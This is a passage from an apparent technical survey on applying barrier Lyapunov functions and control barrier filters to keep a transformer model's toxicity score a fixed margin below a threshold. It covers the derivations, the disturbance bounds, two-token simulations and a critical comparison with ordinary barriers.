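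The survey includes an example of this effect in text, where four passes through GPT-2 XL turned an ordinary English sentence into the word "The" at nearly every position. The experiment shows a tendency of the architecture, but models don't reach this state in normal use. They make only one pass per token, and their vectors remain different enough to carry information.

Some designers try to counteract this tendency. PIDformer, which the survey describes, adds a feedback controller to the transformer's layers to prevent consensus. *Krause Synchronization Transformers* limits attention to tokens that are already similar, so that distinct features don't blend together as the model gets deeper.

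## Barrier Lyapunov functions and a fixed safety margin

A trajectory can satisfy a barrier certificate and still stay very close to the edge of the safe set. If the toxicity threshold is 0.5, the first-token filter that Silvestre and colleagues propose allows the score to stay at 0.499. An error of 0.002 in the classifier could then put the true score over the threshold. For the same transformer model, Singh and colleagues design a filter that keeps the score a fixed distance below the threshold. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without bound as the state nears the edge of this margin.

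### Penalties that become infinite

Barrier Lyapunov functions come from flight control. Ngo, Mahony and Jiang (2005), in *Integrator Backstepping using Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple State Constraints*, wanted to keep an aircraft's climb rate low enough to prevent a stall. To hold a quantity z between −k and k, they added a term proportional to ln(k²/(k² − z²)) to the Lyapunov function. This term is zero at z = 0 and grows to infinity as z approaches either limit. Tee, Tay and Ge (2009), in *Barrier Lyapunov functions for the control of output-constrained nonlinear systems*, later allowed the upper and lower limits to differ, as Rayabagi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *On unified asymmetric barrier Lyapunov functions*.

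In the two-variable example, we can keep q between −1 and 1 with

V = ½ ln(1/(1 − q²)) + ½p²  
u = −p − 2q/(1 − q²)

Under this controller, V' = −q²/(1 − q²) − p², which is never positive. V starts at a finite value and never rises, so q can't reach 1, where V is infinite. For example, q stays below 0.96 when the system starts at (1.5, 0.5).

From that state, no input between −1 and 1 could have kept the system safe, and this controller starts with u = −2.83. Its inputs grow rapidly near the limit. At p = 0.5, u is about −10 when q = 0.9 and −100 when q = 0.99. *Smooth Zone Barrier Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Constrained Control Systems* (Rahimi Nohooji and Voos, 2024) describes this growing effort as typical of traditional barrier Lyapunov methods and proposes a function meant to avoid it.

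### The logarithmic function for a toxicity score

Let h again be the threshold minus the toxicity score, and let m be the margin. Singh and colleagues use

V(h) = ln(h/(h − m))

With m = 0.1, V is 0.22 at h = 0.5, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. It becomes infinite at h = 0.1.

The usual Lyapunov condition, V' ≤ −βV, can't hold indefinitely here. Toxicity scores are never negative, so with a threshold of 0.5, h is at most 0.5 and V is at least 0.22. With β = 2 and a start at h = 0.2, the condition would force V below 0.22 after 0.57 units of time, which is impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore choose a target clearance h_t above the margin and require only

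V' ≤ −β(V − V(h_t))

The constant V(h_t) is called the residual. Below the target clearance, V has to fall towards it. Above the target, V may rise.

To turn this into a condition on h, we divide by the slope of V, which is −m/(h(h − m)). The inequality reverses because the slope is negative:

h' ≥ w(h), where w(h) = β × h(h − m)/m × (V(h) − V(h_t))

With a target of 0.3, the required rate w is 0.115 at h = 0.2, so the clearance must be rising there. At h = 0.5, w is −0.73, so the clearance may fall at a rate of up to 0.73. But w is only 0.044 at h = 0.11 and shrinks to zero at the margin, because V is so steep there that even a slow rise in h reduces it enough.

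### From the required rate to the first token

The input doesn't appear in h', so the filter has to work through h1 = h' + α(h), as in any second-order barrier. Requiring h' ≥ w(h) is the same as requiring h1 ≥ w(h) + α(h). Let s = h' − w(h) be the surplus over the required rate. The filter imposes

s' ≥ −μ(s)

where μ is a class K function. If s starts at zero or above, it stays there, by the usual barrier argument. In terms of the first token's input u, the condition is

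L_f h1 + L_g h1 × u ≥ b, where b = r(h) × h' − μ(s)

and r(h) is the slope of w + α at h. Since b does not contain u, the constraint is linear. The explicit safety filter formula therefore gives the nearest acceptable input to a proposal k, with L_g h1 in place of L_g h and a = L_f h1 + L_g h1 × k − b.

The function α appears on both sides of the constraint and cancels, so it has no effect on which inputs the filter accepts.

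The earlier example of two tokens on a circle, with score 1 − cos φ, illustrates the size of the correction. Suppose the last token is at φ = 25.8°, where h = 0.4, and the first token is 30° ahead. With μ(s) = s, the new filter requires u ≤ −1.23, so the first token must turn back. The ordinary filter with both gains equal to 1 requires only u ≤ 0.92 and would leave a proposed input of zero unchanged.

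If s never becomes negative, the excess of V over V(h_t) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt). V therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting value and V(h_t), which means

h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_t}

A trajectory that starts at h = 0.4 stays at or above 0.3. One that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2 and reaches at least 0.279 after one unit of time.

This floor requires h(0) > m and h'(0) ≥ w(h(0)). The second condition excludes a harmless state at h = 0.2 with a steady score, because its clearance would have to be rising at a rate of at least 0.115. The floor also holds only while the state stays in a region where the first token can influence h1, and the determinant test proposed for this purpose does not ensure that the state stays there.

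That region also excludes every point where the classifier's gradient is zero, including the cleanest possible outputs. Excluding zero-gradient points is unnecessary in the circle example, because at φ = 0 the filter requires only h'' ≥ −0.73, and the drift alone keeps h'' at or above −0.25.

### Classifier error and disturbances

The safety margin can compensate for the error from replacing the classifier with a smooth approximation. If that error is at most η, a margin of m for the approximation guarantees the original classifier a margin of at least m − η.

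Singh and colleagues also consider a disturbance of size at most δ that adds to the first token's input. Let L be the largest value of ‖L_g h1‖ in the region where the guarantee applies. A designer who knows δ can add L × δ to b and keep the full floor. Without that adjustment, the clearance still stays above the margin if

δ ≤ −μ(−w_max)/L

where w_max is the highest required rate between the margin and the target. In the running example, w_max is 0.117, at h = 0.185, so with μ(s) = s the disturbance budget is 0.117/L. The guaranteed floor drops gradually as δ grows. It is 0.27 when L × δ = 0.05 and 0.185 when the disturbance uses the whole budget. For a larger disturbance, the theorem gives no floor above the margin.

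In the circle example, L is at most 0.4 wherever h ≥ 0.1, so the budget is at least 0.29. But the theorem covers only disturbances to the first token's input. Treating a finite stack of layers as a differential equation introduces errors in every token's motion, and Singh and colleagues offer only a sketch, not a theorem, for such errors.

### Simulations with two tokens

All the simulations used one fixed set of weights, a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1, a target clearance of 0.3, β = 2 and a proposed input of zero. The first three rows of the table come from the 150 trials without disturbances mentioned earlier, which all met the theorem's starting conditions. The last two rows come from 40 trials each, in which an adversary chose the disturbance and the filter did not adjust for it.

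| Measure | Ordinary barrier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest clearance | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean of the lowest clearance | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Root-mean-square input | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the threshold, δ = 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the threshold, δ = 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

The new filter kept the score much further from the threshold, but its inputs were about 56 times as large. Singh and colleagues expect the extra effort to be concentrated at clearances below 0.3. But in at least half of the trials, the clearance never fell below 0.3. A better explanation may be that the filter formula also gives very large inputs wherever L_g h1 is close to zero.

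Two of the 150 trials without disturbances (1.3%) broke the 0.1 margin. The theorem assumes that the input changes continuously, while the simulation updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues suggest that this matters most near the margin, where the slope of w becomes infinite. But the slope grows slowly and is only about 6.6 at h = 0.101. Very large inputs held fixed between updates seem at least as likely a cause.

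With δ = 0.10, the margin failed in 42% of trials. A disturbance of that size is within the budget only if L is below 1.17 for the simulated weights. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the budget.

### Lowering the threshold instead

The ordinary filter in these tests was designed to keep the score below 0.5. When the starting clearance is above 0.3, the new filter is designed to keep the score below 0.2. Singh and colleagues did not test both filters with the same limit, which would have been a fairer comparison. The median clearance, measured from each filter's own limit, was 0.08 for the ordinary filter and 0.04 for the new one, so the different limits could account for most of the gain.

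In theory, an ordinary second-order barrier with the threshold lowered to 0.2 gives the same floor. With a first gain of 2, it enforces

h' ≥ −2(h − 0.3)

If h starts above 0.3, it stays there. If it starts lower and is rising fast enough, it continues to rise towards 0.3. The table compares the minimum rates of change of h that the two methods require. A negative number is the fastest fall the method allows.

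| Clearance h | Logarithmic function | Ordinary barrier, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | undefined | 0.42 |
| 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.73 | −0.40 |

The ordinary condition is at least as strict as Singh and colleagues' decay condition at every clearance. This is true in general if the ordinary condition's gain equals β, because V is convex. Any trajectory that starts above the margin and meets the ordinary condition therefore also meets the decay condition.

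The floor depends little on the margin m. Singh and colleagues show that as m shrinks to zero with the target h_t fixed, w(h) approaches βh(1 − h/h_t), and trajectories then satisfy an ordinary exponential barrier condition. The floor remains min{h(0), h_t} throughout.

The ordinary barrier also tolerates larger disturbances. With a second gain of 1, to match μ(s) = s, its floor for a start above the target is 0.3 − L × δ/2. It therefore guarantees a clearance of 0.1 until L × δ reaches 0.4, whereas the logarithmic function guarantees the same clearance only until L × δ reaches 0.117. The logarithmic function tolerates less because its required rate shrinks near the margin, where a stronger push back would help most.

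The top row of the table shows another difference. *Constrained control of input–output linearizable systems using control sharing barrier functions* (Xu, 2018) points out that functions that become infinite at the boundary are defined only inside the set, while ordinary barriers are also defined outside it. If a disturbance or a jump between layers takes h to 0.09, the logarithm is undefined, so the new filter has no condition to enforce. An ordinary barrier still pushes the state back, and Xu and colleagues used this property to prove that the barrier's guarantee weakens gradually under disturbances.

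If we write x = (h − m)/m, Singh and colleagues' function becomes −ln(x/(1 + x)), a barrier that Ames and colleagues had already studied in 2016. Ames and colleagues also introduced barriers that are zero on the boundary, partly because unbounded values can be a problem for controllers that run in real time.

Both methods make the usable region smaller. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) measures such drawbacks in two ways. The controller margin is how much a condition is tightened, and a large one may require inputs that the system cannot supply. The physical margin is the greatest depth of the strip inside the safe set that trajectories may be unable to enter. In the circle example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 confines the last token to within 37° of the cleanest output instead of 60°.

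The logarithmic function does accept more starting states. At h = 0.11, it requires the clearance to rise at a rate of only 0.04, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary barrier. A designer can get a similar effect from an ordinary barrier by choosing a class K function that is flatter below zero. With a slope of 0.2 there, the required rate at h = 0.11 is also about 0.04, but recovery is slower and the barrier tolerates only smaller disturbances.
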